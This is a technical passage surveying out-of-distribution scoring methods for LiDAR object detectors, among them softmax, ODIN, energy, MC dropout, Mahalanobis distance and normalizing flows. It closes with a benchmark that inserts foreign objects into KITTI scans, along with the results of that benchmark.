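This agrees with the prediction, but it is an imperfect test because the hypothesis concerns the size of the logits, and a softmax discards their overall level. The result also changes with the type of object. For a group of motorcycles, scooters, diggers and excavators, the Mahalanobis distance scored higher, at 88.3% against 83.2%.

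A result for street furniture fits the hypothesis less well. Huang and colleagues collected potted plants, signs and bike racks that the detector had misclassified. On these objects, the softmax score reached 82.8%, while a normalizing flow, which models how common each feature vector is among known objects, reached 91.7%. The flow used the detector's own feature map, so the detector's features contain information that helps separate a bike rack from a pedestrian, but the class score loses it.

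That information could be an unusual combination of familiar features rather than a feature for metal bars, in which case the result would be consistent with the hypothesis. The flow could also be detecting signs of the insertion itself, because Huang and colleagues did not remove the points that an inserted object would have hidden. But the result does count against the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which the network cannot represent the difference at all.

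*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes a method for images that looks for new features directly. It takes the features at a chosen layer and calculates how much of them the later layers use to produce the final encoding. The novelty score is

novelty = 1 − cos(angle between the features and the part that explains the encoding)

If the features are (3, 4) and the later layers respond only to the first component, the cosine is 3/5 and the novelty is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If the features were (3, 0), the novelty would be 0. The method relies on early layers that pick up a wide range of patterns because they were trained on large amounts of data. A LiDAR detector trained on a few thousand street scans may not have early layers that respond to metal bars.

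Training on more classes is another possible remedy, since it forces the network to learn more features. This helps image classifiers recognize unknown classes, even when the extra classes are not used in the final score. However, LiDAR datasets have few labelled classes.

### What a background class and sigmoid heads change

Object detectors train on many examples they are supposed to ignore, so one might expect them to handle unknown objects better than classifiers do. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther et al., 2020) examined this for camera images by comparing how different detectors reject anything outside their target classes.

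Early detectors such as OverFeat used a softmax without a background class, so they had to assign every part of the image to a known class. This caused so many false detections that researchers gave up the design. The later Faster R-CNN has a background class, but when trained on 20 classes that did not include elephants, it still classified an elephant as a cow with a confidence of 0.96. RetinaNet, like the original PointPillars, uses a separate sigmoid for each class. It classified an unknown object as a cow with a confidence of 0.77.

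These are single examples, but Dhamija and colleagues give a general reason for them. There are endlessly many kinds of objects a detector should ignore, and the training images contain only a small sample of them. A detector with a background class learns to reject grass, trees and sky because they are in that sample. We have no reason to expect it to reject an elephant, which shares more features with a cow than with grass.

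A sigmoid head can give every class a low score, but it does not prevent high scores far from the training examples. If the pedestrian logit is a weighted sum of features, all feature vectors with a pedestrian score above 0.5 lie on one side of a flat boundary, and that side extends infinitely. Dhamija and colleagues call this unbounded open space risk. Adding a background class moves the boundary but does not enclose the pedestrian training examples.

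Rejecting every box whose highest score is "background" would also be impractical, because it would remove many real objects. Dhamija and colleagues found that the background score is higher than the correct class's score even for objects of known classes, so detectors apply a threshold to each class score separately.

Detectors of the YOLO family have an additional output called objectness, which is meant to be the probability that a box contains a known object. According to Dhamija and colleagues, it is also high for many unknown objects. It is therefore poor at filtering them out, though it could help find objects that fit none of the classes.

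How much of this applies to LiDAR depends on the object. A scanner measures size in metres, so a LiDAR detector could rule out that an elephant is a cow because the elephant is much too big. It could not use size to tell a bike rack from a person if the two are equally tall and wide.

### Why density models can prefer unknown inputs

If class scores are unreliable, an obvious alternative is to ignore the classes and model the training data themselves. A density model learns how likely each possible input is, and an unlikely input counts as unknown. The normalizing flow mentioned above is a model of this type. It transforms an input x into a vector f(x) that follows a simple distribution, usually a multidimensional bell curve, and calculates the density as

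log p(x) = log p(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term corrects for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around x.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that such models can assign higher density to unfamiliar data than to data like their training data. They trained a flow called Glow on one set of images and measured the density it assigned to images from another. The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density.

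| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unknown images |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 2.96 | Handwritten digits: 1.83 |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 3.46 | House numbers: 2.39 |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a difference of 1.07 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, and each bit doubles the density. The model therefore assigned far higher densities to house numbers than to new photographs of dogs and trucks, even though its training data contained no house numbers. Two other types of density model made the same mistake. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher densities to the photographs.

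Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the average and spread of the data by analysing a simpler flow, whose stretching is the same for all inputs. The problem remained in this flow, so differences in the stretching term can't be the only cause, even though the term was much larger for house numbers. For example, if a model has learned a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and all the unknown data lie within 0.1 of the centre, they are near the peak and get a higher density than most of the known data. This would also explain why the effect occurs in only one direction.

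In high dimensions, a probability density can be highest where data almost never occur. If each of the 384 numbers in a cell of the PointPillars feature map independently followed a standard normal distribution, the density would be highest where all of them are zero. But the squares of the 384 numbers would add up to about 384, so a typical vector would have a length of about 19.6, and hardly any vector in the known data would be shorter than 17.

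*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes checking whether an input's density is close to the usual value for known data, so that inputs with an unusually high density also count as unknown. The test caught the unknown images in several of the difficult cases, but it accepts any unknown input whose density is in the normal range.

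These experiments used whole images, whereas Huang and colleagues applied their flow to the feature vectors of single detections, where the paradox may be weaker. Their flow had the best overall AUROC, but only by 0.3 percentage points, and on one group of inserted objects it was about ten points behind the softmax score.

### When no score can separate known from unknown

Some errors would remain even with a perfect density model, because known and unknown objects can produce the same scan, as a pedestrian and a signpost may at a distance. Li and colleagues note that objects of a single class vary widely in 3D data with viewpoint, scale and changes of shape, which makes such overlaps more likely.

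Overlap between the scans of known and unknown objects limits the AUROC that a method can reach. Suppose that 20% of known objects and 20% of unknown objects produce indistinguishable scans, and that an ideal method separates all the others perfectly. In 4% of random pairs of one known and one unknown object, both objects are in the ambiguous group. The method can only guess in these cases, so it gets 2% of all pairs wrong, and its AUROC cannot exceed 98%.

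The effect on FPR-95 is larger. To accept 95% of known objects, the method must accept the 80% that are clear and three quarters of the ambiguous 20%. It then accepts three quarters of the ambiguous unknown objects too, which is 15% of all unknown objects. More training data would not change this, but driving closer would, because the scanner would record more points on each object.

The other obstacle is that the training data may not determine which objects are unknown. For example, two cities could record identical training scans, none of which contains an electric scooter, but scooter riders could count as pedestrians in one city and as unknown in the other. A method that learns only from these scans gives a scooter rider the same score in both cities, so at any threshold it is wrong in one of them.

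Making a detector less confident about unknown objects requires an assumption about what those objects look like, or examples of them. Hein and colleagues made such an assumption by training on noise images, which helped with noise and house numbers but not with photographs similar to the training images. For a LiDAR detector, useful examples would have to resemble pedestrians, cyclists and cars so closely that the detector confuses them with these classes.

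## How OOD methods for classifiers are adapted to single detections

Researchers developed most OOD methods for image classifiers, which produce one list of logits and one set of features per image. A LiDAR detector may report no boxes in one scan and thirty in the next, and it may mistake a bike rack between two real pedestrians for another pedestrian. A single score for the whole scan would not identify the wrong box, so each box needs its own logits or feature vector. The formulas from image classification then apply to each box almost unchanged.

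### A feature vector for each box

The feature map covers everything around the vehicle, including walls and trees, but Huang and colleagues take only one vector from it for each box. In PointPillars, every box comes from an anchor, and every anchor belongs to one cell of the map. After non-maximum suppression picks the final boxes, they trace each box back to its anchor and take the vector at that anchor's cell.

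Some OOD methods also have to learn what the vectors of known objects look like. For these, Huang and colleagues collect the vectors at all anchors that matched a labelled object in the training scans. One object can match several anchors, and each match adds a separate example. Cars probably supply more vectors per object than pedestrians, because shifting a car-sized box by one cell hardly changes its overlap with the label.

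Huang and colleagues also take vectors from three earlier layers, called conv2x, conv4x and conv8x. Where a layer has fewer cells than the map that holds the anchors, they use nearest-neighbour upsampling, which copies each vector into all the finer cells it covers. If conv8x has one cell for every eight pillars in each direction, as its name suggests, a cell is 1.28 m wide, and two pedestrians walking side by side could get the same vector.

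Kösel and colleagues wanted a procedure that would also work for detectors without anchors, such as CenterPoint, so they take the features at the centre of each predicted box. The centre rarely falls in the middle of a feature-map cell, so they use bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four nearest cells. Suppose the centre lies a quarter of the way from the two left-hand cells to the two right-hand ones, and halfway between the upper and lower cells. The left-hand cells then get a weight of 0.375 each and the right-hand cells 0.125 each, so a feature with a value of 2 in both left-hand cells and 6 in both right-hand cells becomes 3. Some image detectors instead pool features over the whole box, which Kösel and colleagues avoided because it takes more computation.

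With either procedure, the vector describes the object's surroundings as well as the object, because convolutions mix each cell with its neighbours. The vector for a pedestrian, for example, also depends on a fence behind her. A score based on features may therefore flag an ordinary pedestrian in unusual surroundings.

### Joining the logits of several heatmaps

In PointPillars, the logits come from the same anchor as the feature vector. CenterPoint has several output heads, each with heatmaps for a group of similar classes. Kösel and colleagues join the raw logits from these heatmaps into one list that covers all ten known nuScenes classes at each location.

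A softmax over the joined list of logits compares the classes with each other, which CenterPoint's training does not do because its sigmoids treat each class separately. This comparison can reveal a conflict between classes that the highest sigmoid score does not show. Suppose that the bicycle and pedestrian logits at a stroller are both 1 and the other eight are −6. The highest sigmoid score is 0.73, the same as for a detection where the pedestrian logit is 1 and the other nine are −6. The highest softmax score is 0.50 for the stroller and 0.99 for the other detection.

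### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest OOD score is the highest softmax score of any class:

s(x) = max_k e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the softmax score as a baseline for image classifiers in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They warned that it is a misleading measure of confidence on its own, since it can be high for wrong predictions and unknown inputs. The method only requires that known inputs generally score higher than unknown ones.

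*Igeood* (2022) notes that softmax scores are usually spiky, which is a practical weakness. If most known and unknown objects score close to 1, a threshold has little room to separate them. The score takes almost no computation.

### ODIN

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changed the softmax score in two ways and named the result ODIN. The first change divides every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

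S_k(x; T) = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

At a temperature of 1,000, all the scores lie close to 1/K, but their order across detections can differ from the order at a temperature of 1. When u is very small, e^u is nearly 1 + u, so the highest score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the highest logit and the others. In the made-up example below, the detections rank in opposite orders at the two temperatures.

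| Logits | Gaps to the highest logit | Average gap | Highest softmax, T = 1 | Highest softmax, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 0 | 1 and 6 | 3.5 | 0.73 | 0.33411 |
| 3, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.33389 |

A real truck that looks somewhat like a bus and nothing like a pedestrian could produce the logits 6, 5 and 0. Liang and colleagues observed this pattern in photographs. An image of a dog had a dog logit close to its cat logit and far above its car and truck logits, while an unknown image had one high logit and others that were close together. An ordinary softmax gives the dog a lower score because its cat logit is also high, and a high temperature largely removes this effect.

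The second change alters the input. ODIN calculates how each input value affects the highest score and moves every value by a small step ε in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log S(x; T))

The logarithm of the score then rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for known images, so the step increases their scores more. Suppose a known and an unknown image both score 0.70, ε is 0.001, and the sums are 200 for the known image and 50 for the unknown one. The known image's score rises to about 0.86 and the unknown image's to about 0.74.

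ODIN's input perturbation is awkward to transfer to a detector. Each box has its own score and therefore its own gradient, so a scan with 27 boxes could need 27 backward passes and 27 further runs of the detector. A LiDAR scan also mixes coordinates in metres with intensities, and a point that crosses into another pillar changes the network's input abruptly. Kösel and colleagues set the temperature to 1,000 and left out the perturbation, so their version of ODIN takes no more computation than the ordinary softmax score.

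The original method also required examples of unknown inputs. Liang and colleagues used 1,000 images from each unknown dataset to choose the temperature and step size, although they report that the choice of dataset appeared unimportant. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) searches for the step size without using unknown data.

### MaxLogit

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the highest logit itself:

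s(x) = max_k z_k

One reason to use MaxLogit is that softmax scores fall when several known classes look alike. If a truck has a logit of 8 for both "truck" and "construction vehicle", neither softmax score can exceed 0.5, even though the object is familiar. MaxLogit still gives it a score of 8. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted a score for classifiers that can assign several labels to one image. Such classifiers use sigmoids, as the original PointPillars and CenterPoint do, so a softmax does not fit them naturally.

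MaxLogit adds little for a detector with sigmoid outputs. The sigmoid increases with the logit, so ranking detections by their highest logit gives the same order as ranking them by their highest sigmoid score. This order can differ from a ranking by CenterPoint's own confidence only when a box comes from one class and the joined list of logits contains a higher value for another.

### Energy

The energy score combines all the logits:

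E(x) = −T · ln(e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

A low energy means that the input looks normal, so the usual OOD score is −E. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020), the motivation is that a softmax discards the overall level of the logits. With a temperature of 1, the two scores have an exact relation:

ln(maximum softmax) = E(x) + max_k z_k

Adding 10 to every logit raises the last term by 10 and lowers the energy by 10, so the softmax score stays the same, as the first two rows below show.

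| Logits | Maximum softmax | Average gap (ODIN, high T) | MaxLogit | Energy | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.965 | 4 | 4 | −4.04 | 4.04 |
| 14, 10, 10 | 0.965 | 4 | 14 | −14.04 | 14.04 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.495 | 2 | 4 | −4.70 | 4.70 |

Liu and colleagues found a similar pair among real images. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 gave a softmax score of 1.0 to a photograph from a known class and 0.99 to an image of a house number, which belongs to an unknown class. The values of −E for the two images were 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

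In the third row, two classes have equal support. This detection scores as less normal than the one in the first row under the softmax score and ODIN, equally normal under MaxLogit, and more normal under −E. If the two classes tie because the object is a stroller that looks partly like a bicycle and partly like a pedestrian, −E changes in the wrong direction. The effect is limited, because −E can exceed the highest logit by at most ln K, or 2.3 for ten classes.

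Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy E of known inputs. Suppose the softmax scores for a labelled car are 0.7 for car, 0.2 for pedestrian and 0.1 for cyclist. A small training step changes the logits in the proportions +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The change in −E is the average of these weighted by the softmax scores, 0.21 − 0.04 − 0.01 = +0.16, so the energy falls. The argument shows only a tendency, because adding a constant to all logits shifts the energy but leaves the softmax loss unchanged, so two networks with the same loss could have quite different energies.

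The level of the logits is more meaningful in a sigmoid detector, because training pushes all of them down wherever there is only background. But the second row of the table is then hard to interpret, because logits of 14, 10 and 10 would give car, pedestrian and cyclist each a probability close to 1, yet the object would score as extremely normal under −E.

In detectors with a separate background logit, including that logit in the energy also makes a box look more like a known object as the evidence for background grows. Suppose the logits for the known classes are −1, 2 and 0, with 2 for pedestrian. Raising the background logit from 0 to 2 lowers the pedestrian's softmax score from 0.76 to 0.46, but raises −E, which should be higher for known objects, from 2.28 to 2.78. Leaving the background logit out of the energy avoids this.

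Kösel and colleagues use a temperature of 1, so their energy score has no parameter to tune. Liu and colleagues also describe a version that retrains the classifier with unknown images to widen the energy gap. That version is not post-hoc, and it depends on finding suitable unknown examples.

### Monte Carlo dropout

All the scores so far come from a single run of the detector. Monte Carlo dropout runs part of the detector repeatedly and measures how much the outputs vary. The runs differ because dropout, a training technique that switches off a random share of a layer's units at each step, is left on. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that dropout can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, and each run with dropout draws an approximate sample from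 that distribution.

With N runs that give class probabilities p_1 to p_N and an average of p̄, three scores follow from the entropy H(p) = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k:

predictive entropy = H(p̄)

aleatoric entropy = (1/N) · Σ_n H(p_n)

mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/N) · Σ_n H(p_n)

Predictive entropy measures the total uncertainty. Aleatoric entropy measures the part that comes from ambiguous data, such as a distant object with few points. Mutual information measures how much the runs disagree, which is meant to reflect epistemic uncertainty, the part that more training data could remove. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits this decomposition to Houlsby and colleagues. The table shows the decomposition for a choice between "pedestrian" and "not a pedestrian".

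| Pedestrian probability in the runs | Predictive entropy | Aleatoric entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 in every run | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.99 in half the runs, 0.01 in the other half | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 in every run | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

In theory, mutual information suits OOD detection best. A real pedestrian far away should resemble the first row, and an unknown object should resemble the second. Predictive entropy is the same for both, aleatoric entropy is higher for the pedestrian, and only mutual information is higher for the unknown object. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes mutual information as an indicator of regions where training data are limited or conflicting.

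The third row shows how the method can fail. If every run classifies a bike rack as a pedestrian with a probability of 0.99, all three scores are low. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy. They also found that a dropout network stayed confident in some regions away from the training data.

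Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer (2018), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, applied Monte Carlo dropout to a LiDAR vehicle detector. Their network first proposes regions that may contain a vehicle. It then passes each proposal forty times through three fully connected layers of 512 units, with a dropout rate of 0.5. Because the proposal stays fixed, its forty outputs can be grouped together, and an anchor can serve the same purpose in PointPillars. Feng and colleagues also estimated aleatoric uncertainty, using a separate output for sensor noise. They found that it depended on distance and occlusion, whereas epistemic uncertainty was related to detection accuracy.

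They also computed a score from the boxes, which an image classifier does not predict. Each run predicts the eight corners of the box, or 24 coordinates, and the total variance is the sum of these coordinates' variances across runs. If a box slides 0.1 m forward in half the runs and 0.1 m backward in the rest, eight coordinates have a variance of 0.01 m² each, so the total is 0.08 m². This score could flag an object whose class is stable but whose size or position is not.

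Huang and colleagues applied the three entropy scores to PointPillars. They added a dropout layer with a rate of 0.5 after each deconvolution block. Each block enlarges the features from one of the detector's three scales to a common size. Only the detection head follows the dropout layers, so all runs share the same features and differ in which of them reach the head. The runs can therefore show little of the uncertainty about the features themselves.

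The position of the dropout layers also determines how long inference takes. Running all of PointPillars forty times at 16 milliseconds a run would take 640 milliseconds, while a scanner that turns ten times a second produces a new scan every 100 milliseconds. Repeating only the head would take far less time.

### Mahalanobis distance

The remaining scores use the feature vector h instead of the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, describe each known class by a Gaussian, a multidimensional bell curve. They calculate the mean vector μ_k of each class from the training data and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The score is

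M(x) = max_k −(h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k)

The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the nearest class mean is that of pedestrians, at (0, 0). A detection at (0, 6) scores −36/9 = −4, while one at (4, 0) scores −16/1 = −16, even though it is closer to the pedestrian mean in Euclidean distance.

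Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussians with a link to the softmax. If all classes are equally common and follow Gaussians with the same covariance, the formula for each class's probability contains the term hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h. This term is identical for all classes, so it cancels, leaving a softmax over linear functions of h, as in a classifier's last layer. The cancelled term grows as h moves away from all the classes. The Mahalanobis distance keeps this term, so it can be large for an object that is far from every class, even if the object is much closer to one class than to the others.

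The converse does not hold, because features can produce good softmax scores without being Gaussian. In LiDAR data, the features of nearby and distant cars may form separate clusters. Their common mean would then lie between the clusters, where there are hardly any cars, and an unknown object with features at that mean would get the best possible in-distribution score.

Lee and colleagues add an input perturbation like ODIN's and combine the distances computed at several layers, with weights learned on validation examples. Huang and colleagues use a simpler version that computes the distance at one layer at a time, or on the logits.

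The method stores the class means and the inverse covariance matrix. With three classes and 384 features, that is 3 × 384 + 384², or 148,608 numbers, which take up about 0.6 megabytes at four bytes each. The covariance matrix is invertible only if the training vectors vary in every direction, which requires more vectors than features. Otherwise, a pseudo-inverse can replace the inverse.

### One-class support vector machine

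A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around known data without assuming a bell curve. It first maps each vector h into another space by a function φ, then looks for a flat boundary that has nearly all training examples on one side and lies as far as possible from the origin:

minimize ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νn)) · Σ_i ξ_i

subject to w · φ(h_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0

Here n is the number of training examples, w sets the direction of the boundary and ρ its offset, and ξ_i measures how far example i falls on the wrong side. The constant ν limits the share of training examples on the wrong side. A new detection's score is w · φ(h) − ρ, and a negative score means the detection lies outside the boundary. For example, if φ leaves h unchanged, w = (0.6, 0.8) and ρ = 2, then h = (2, 2) scores 0.8 and h = (1, 1) scores −0.6.

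Huang and colleagues train one SVM per known class and use the highest score. They set ν to 0.01, so at most about 1% of the training vectors should lie outside the boundary of their own class.

Huang and colleagues also set the constant γ to 2.0. The common Gaussian version of the method uses φ only to compute the similarity of two vectors, e^(−γ‖a − b‖²). With this γ, two vectors at a distance of 1 have a similarity of 0.14, and at a distance of 3 it is practically zero. Differences add up over hundreds of features, so unless the features have a small scale, even two ordinary cars could be too far apart to count as similar. New objects would then get almost the same score whether they were known or unknown. Huang and colleagues do not report how they scaled the features.

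### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow can represent several clusters and curved shapes. The OOD score is the log density of the detection's feature vector:

log p(h) = log p(f(h)) + log |det ∂f/∂h|

The transformation f must be invertible, and for a general network with hundreds of features its determinant is expensive to compute. The RealNVP design, which both Huang and colleagues and Kösel and colleagues use, avoids this by splitting the vector into two parts, h_a and h_b. Each layer leaves one part alone and uses it to scale and shift the other:

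y_a = h_a

y_b = h_b · e^(s(h_a)) + t(h_a)

Small neural networks calculate s and t. The logarithm of the determinant is the sum of the values of s, and reversing the layer takes only a subtraction and a division. Successive layers swap the roles of the two parts so that the whole vector changes.

For example, a flow with one layer and two features might have s(1) = −0.69 and t(1) = −1. Since e^(−0.69) is about 0.5, the layer halves the second feature and subtracts 1, so the vector (1, 3) becomes (1, 0.5). The log density of (1, 0.5) under a standard normal distribution is −½(1² + 0.5²) − ln(2π), or −2.46. Adding s(1) to account for the halving gives −3.16 for the original vector. The vector (1, 9) becomes (1, 3.5) and has a log density of −9.16. The difference is 6, so (1, 3) is e^6, or about 400, times as likely as (1, 9).

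These flows learn one density for all known classes, so their score, unlike the Mahalanobis distance, does not depend on the class the detector predicted. A bike rack reported as a pedestrian could therefore pass as normal because its vector resembles that of a car. Unknown objects can also lie in the densest region and so look normal, as sometimes happens with whole images.

Huang and colleagues trained their flow for 2,320 steps on batches of eight, which is five passes through their 3,712 training scans if each batch holds eight scans. Kösel and colleagues used a flow with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 1,024 on vectors of 512 features. Neither method changes the base detector, but the flow is a second network that has to be trained, stored and run on each box.

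### Setting the threshold with known objects only

Developers cannot collect examples of every unknown object, so they set the threshold for an OOD score using known objects. They run the detector on labelled scans, match its boxes to known objects, and sort the scores of the matched boxes. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold from known data, as do Kösel and colleagues, who give accepting 95% of known objects as an example. If higher scores are accepted, applying that target to 1,000 known detections puts the threshold just above the 50th-lowest score. This procedure does not determine what share of unknown objects the vehicle will accept.

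The scans used to set the threshold should not come from the training data. A detector tends to be more confident about objects it has trained on, so a threshold based on their scores would be too strict for new ones. Using more detections also makes the threshold more precise. With 1,000 independent detections, the true acceptance rate will usually lie within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%, compared with about 4.4 points for 100 detections.

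A single threshold can also spread its errors unevenly. If the 1,000 detections include 50 cyclists, and the cyclists have the lowest scores, the threshold rejects every cyclist and still accepts 95% of known objects. A separate threshold for each class, or for each range of distances, would prevent this, but the cyclist threshold would then be based on only 50 examples.

### What each method needs

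The table leaves out the threshold, which every method needs.

| Method | Input to the score | Preparation | Extra work for each scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, MaxLogit, energy | Logits | None | Almost none |
| ODIN without perturbation | Logits | Choice of temperature | Almost none |
| ODIN with perturbation | Logits and input gradient | Choice of temperature and step size | A backward pass and another run, possibly for each box |
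| Monte Carlo dropout | Class probabilities from several runs | Training the detector with dropout | Repeated runs of all layers after the first dropout layer |
| Mahalanobis distance | Feature vector | Class means and inverse covariance matrix | A matrix multiplication per box and class |
| One-class SVM | Feature vector | Training one SVM per class | One evaluation per box and class |
| Normalizing flow | Feature vector | Training a second network | One run of that network per box |

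None of these methods strictly needs unknown objects for training, unlike classifiers that learn from synthetic training outliers. But researchers can still use unknown objects to choose settings, as Liang and colleagues did when they tuned ODIN. Huang and colleagues tried several layers for each feature-based method and reported the one with the best OOD results. A developer without unknown test objects would have to choose the layer some other way, and might choose a worse one.

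## Tests with foreign objects inserted into real scans

To compare OOD scores, researchers need scans that contain unknown objects and a record of where those objects are. Huang and colleagues produced these by adding foreign objects to KITTI scans. They rejected withholding some labelled classes from training, a common method with camera images, because LiDAR datasets label only a handful of classes and a detector may not report the withheld objects at all.

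### How an object gets into a scan

Huang and colleagues start with a database of point clouds, each showing a single foreign object from a LiDAR simulator or a real scan. They adjust the intensities of these points to match the intensity distribution in KITTI. They then pick an object and a KITTI scan at random, and place the object in the scan at its original distance from the sensor.

Moving an inserted object closer to the sensor or farther away would give it the wrong number of points for its new position. *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) warns that adding dense objects far away or sparse ones nearby to training scans could lead a detector to learn that point density is unrelated to distance.

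The object's direction from the sensor, or azimuth, can change freely, and Huang and colleagues choose it at random. For example, a signboard recorded 12 m ahead and 5 m to the left could move to 5 m ahead and 12 m to the right. It stays 13 m away, and its recorded side still faces the sensor. *PanoNet3D* (2020) had already used such rotations to vary training scans, but only up to 45 degrees.

The method then adds the object's points to the scan. It does not delete the points behind the object, which a real object would have hidden from the scanner.

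Huang and colleagues keep a modified scan only if the inserted object overlaps no existing object, the detector reports it with a confidence above 0.3, and the predictions for the original objects do not change. For example, they would discard a scan in which an inserted signboard overlaps a parked car or scores only 0.12. If placing the signboard in another direction avoids the overlap, raises its score to 0.74, and leaves the predicted box around the car unchanged, they would keep that scan.

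### Four sources of objects

The simulated objects come from CARLA, and the real ones from three other sources:

- **KITTI ignored objects** are objects that the KITTI benchmark leaves out of its evaluation. Huang and colleagues do not list them, but they are presumably objects with KITTI's other labels, such as vans and trucks.
- **KITTI false positives** are background objects that the detector reported as pedestrians. Huang and colleagues sorted them by hand into potted plants, bike racks, low traffic signs, sidewalk signs and thin signs.
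- **Waymo vehicles** are motorcycles, scooters, diggers and excavators, all of which the Waymo dataset labels as vehicles.

Huang and colleagues split the 7,481 labelled KITTI scans into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. They used the training scans to train PointPillars and to extract the feature vectors for the OOD methods. They resampled the known and unknown objects to balance the classes, so that a common class could not dominate the result. They repeated the process three times, from generating the scans to training and evaluation, and averaged the results.

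### Results on KITTI

Each cell gives the AUROC followed by the FPR-95, both in per cent. The first three uncertainty scores after the softmax come from Monte Carlo dropout.

| Method | All objects | CARLA | KITTI ignored | KITTI false positives | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 89.95 / 33.83 | 96.04 / 10.39 | 95.58 / 21.23 | 82.84 / 36.41 | 83.18 / 52.17 |
| Predictive entropy | 83.49 / 39.60 | 85.34 / 35.55 | 78.65 / 41.66 | 86.92 / 29.69 | 80.64 / 53.69 |
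| Aleatoric entropy | 83.09 / 41.77 | 85.30 / 37.87 | 78.24 / 43.93 | 86.76 / 30.09 | 80.01 / 53.97 |
| Mutual information | 60.48 / 97.07 | 45.04 / 98.75 | 52.09 / 99.13 | 70.62 / 85.78 | 67.53 / 90.14 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 83.77 / 51.01 | 88.34 / 37.49 | 86.25 / 54.35 | 72.48 / 59.52 | 88.30 / 43.53 |
| One-class SVM | 65.44 / 66.20 | 66.49 / 63.49 | 66.95 / 62.58 | 63.22 / 72.03 | 64.74 / 67.81 |
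| Normalizing flow | 90.28 / 26.72 | 93.63 / 19.90 | 85.81 / 31.17 | 91.71 / 16.25 | 85.44 / 33.03 |

The flow and the softmax score are practically tied on overall AUROC. Their 0.3-point difference is smaller than the variation in the flow's result between repeats, which was about 0.5 points. The flow is clearly better on FPR-95, where its result is seven points lower.

On KITTI, the flow's AUROC is about nine points higher than the softmax score's for the false positives but about ten points lower for the ignored objects.

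Part of the flow's lead on the false positives comes from how the objects were chosen. They are plants, racks and signs that the detector had reported as pedestrians, so the class score had already failed on them. Huang and colleagues confirm that these objects tend to have high softmax scores. A random sample of potted plants would include those the detector had correctly ignored and so avoid this bias, but the detector might never draw a box around most of them.

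Mutual information, which in theory suits OOD detection best, performed worst. Its AUROC on CARLA objects was 45%, which is below chance, but results varied by 4 points between repeats, so it may not differ from 50%. Either way, the predictions from the dropout runs differed no more for simulated foreign objects than for ordinary cars and pedestrians, perhaps partly because all runs share the same features. Huang and colleagues conclude that mutual information and the one-class SVM may not be suitable for this task.

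### The mix of objects decides the winner

AUROC is the share of pairs of one known and one unknown object that the detector's score ranks correctly. If the known objects stay the same, the AUROC for a mixture of several groups of unknown objects is therefore the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by each group's share of the unknown objects. This makes it easy to calculate the AUROC for other mixtures of these groups.

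| Mixture of unknown objects | Maximum softmax | Normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares of the four sources | 89.4 | 89.1 |
| Half KITTI false positives, the rest in equal shares | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| Half KITTI ignored objects, the rest in equal shares | 91.5 | 88.0 |

If each kind of object had made up an equal share, the softmax score would have performed slightly better than the flow. To choose between the two methods from these results, a developer would need to know which unknown objects a vehicle will meet and how often. The procedure for generating the scans doesn't provide that information, because the shares depend on how many objects of each kind Huang and colleagues collected and how many passed the three conditions.

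Huang and colleagues looked for a pattern in the objects' uncertainty and found that the flow did better on the groups with higher aleatoric and lower epistemic uncertainty, the CARLA objects and the false positives. With only four groups, this could easily be a coincidence. They suggest combining several methods but did not test a combination.

### Which layers worked best

The Mahalanobis distance and the flow worked best on the final backbone feature map, which PointPillars uses to predict boxes. The one-class SVM worked best on conv8x, the last of the three intermediate layers.

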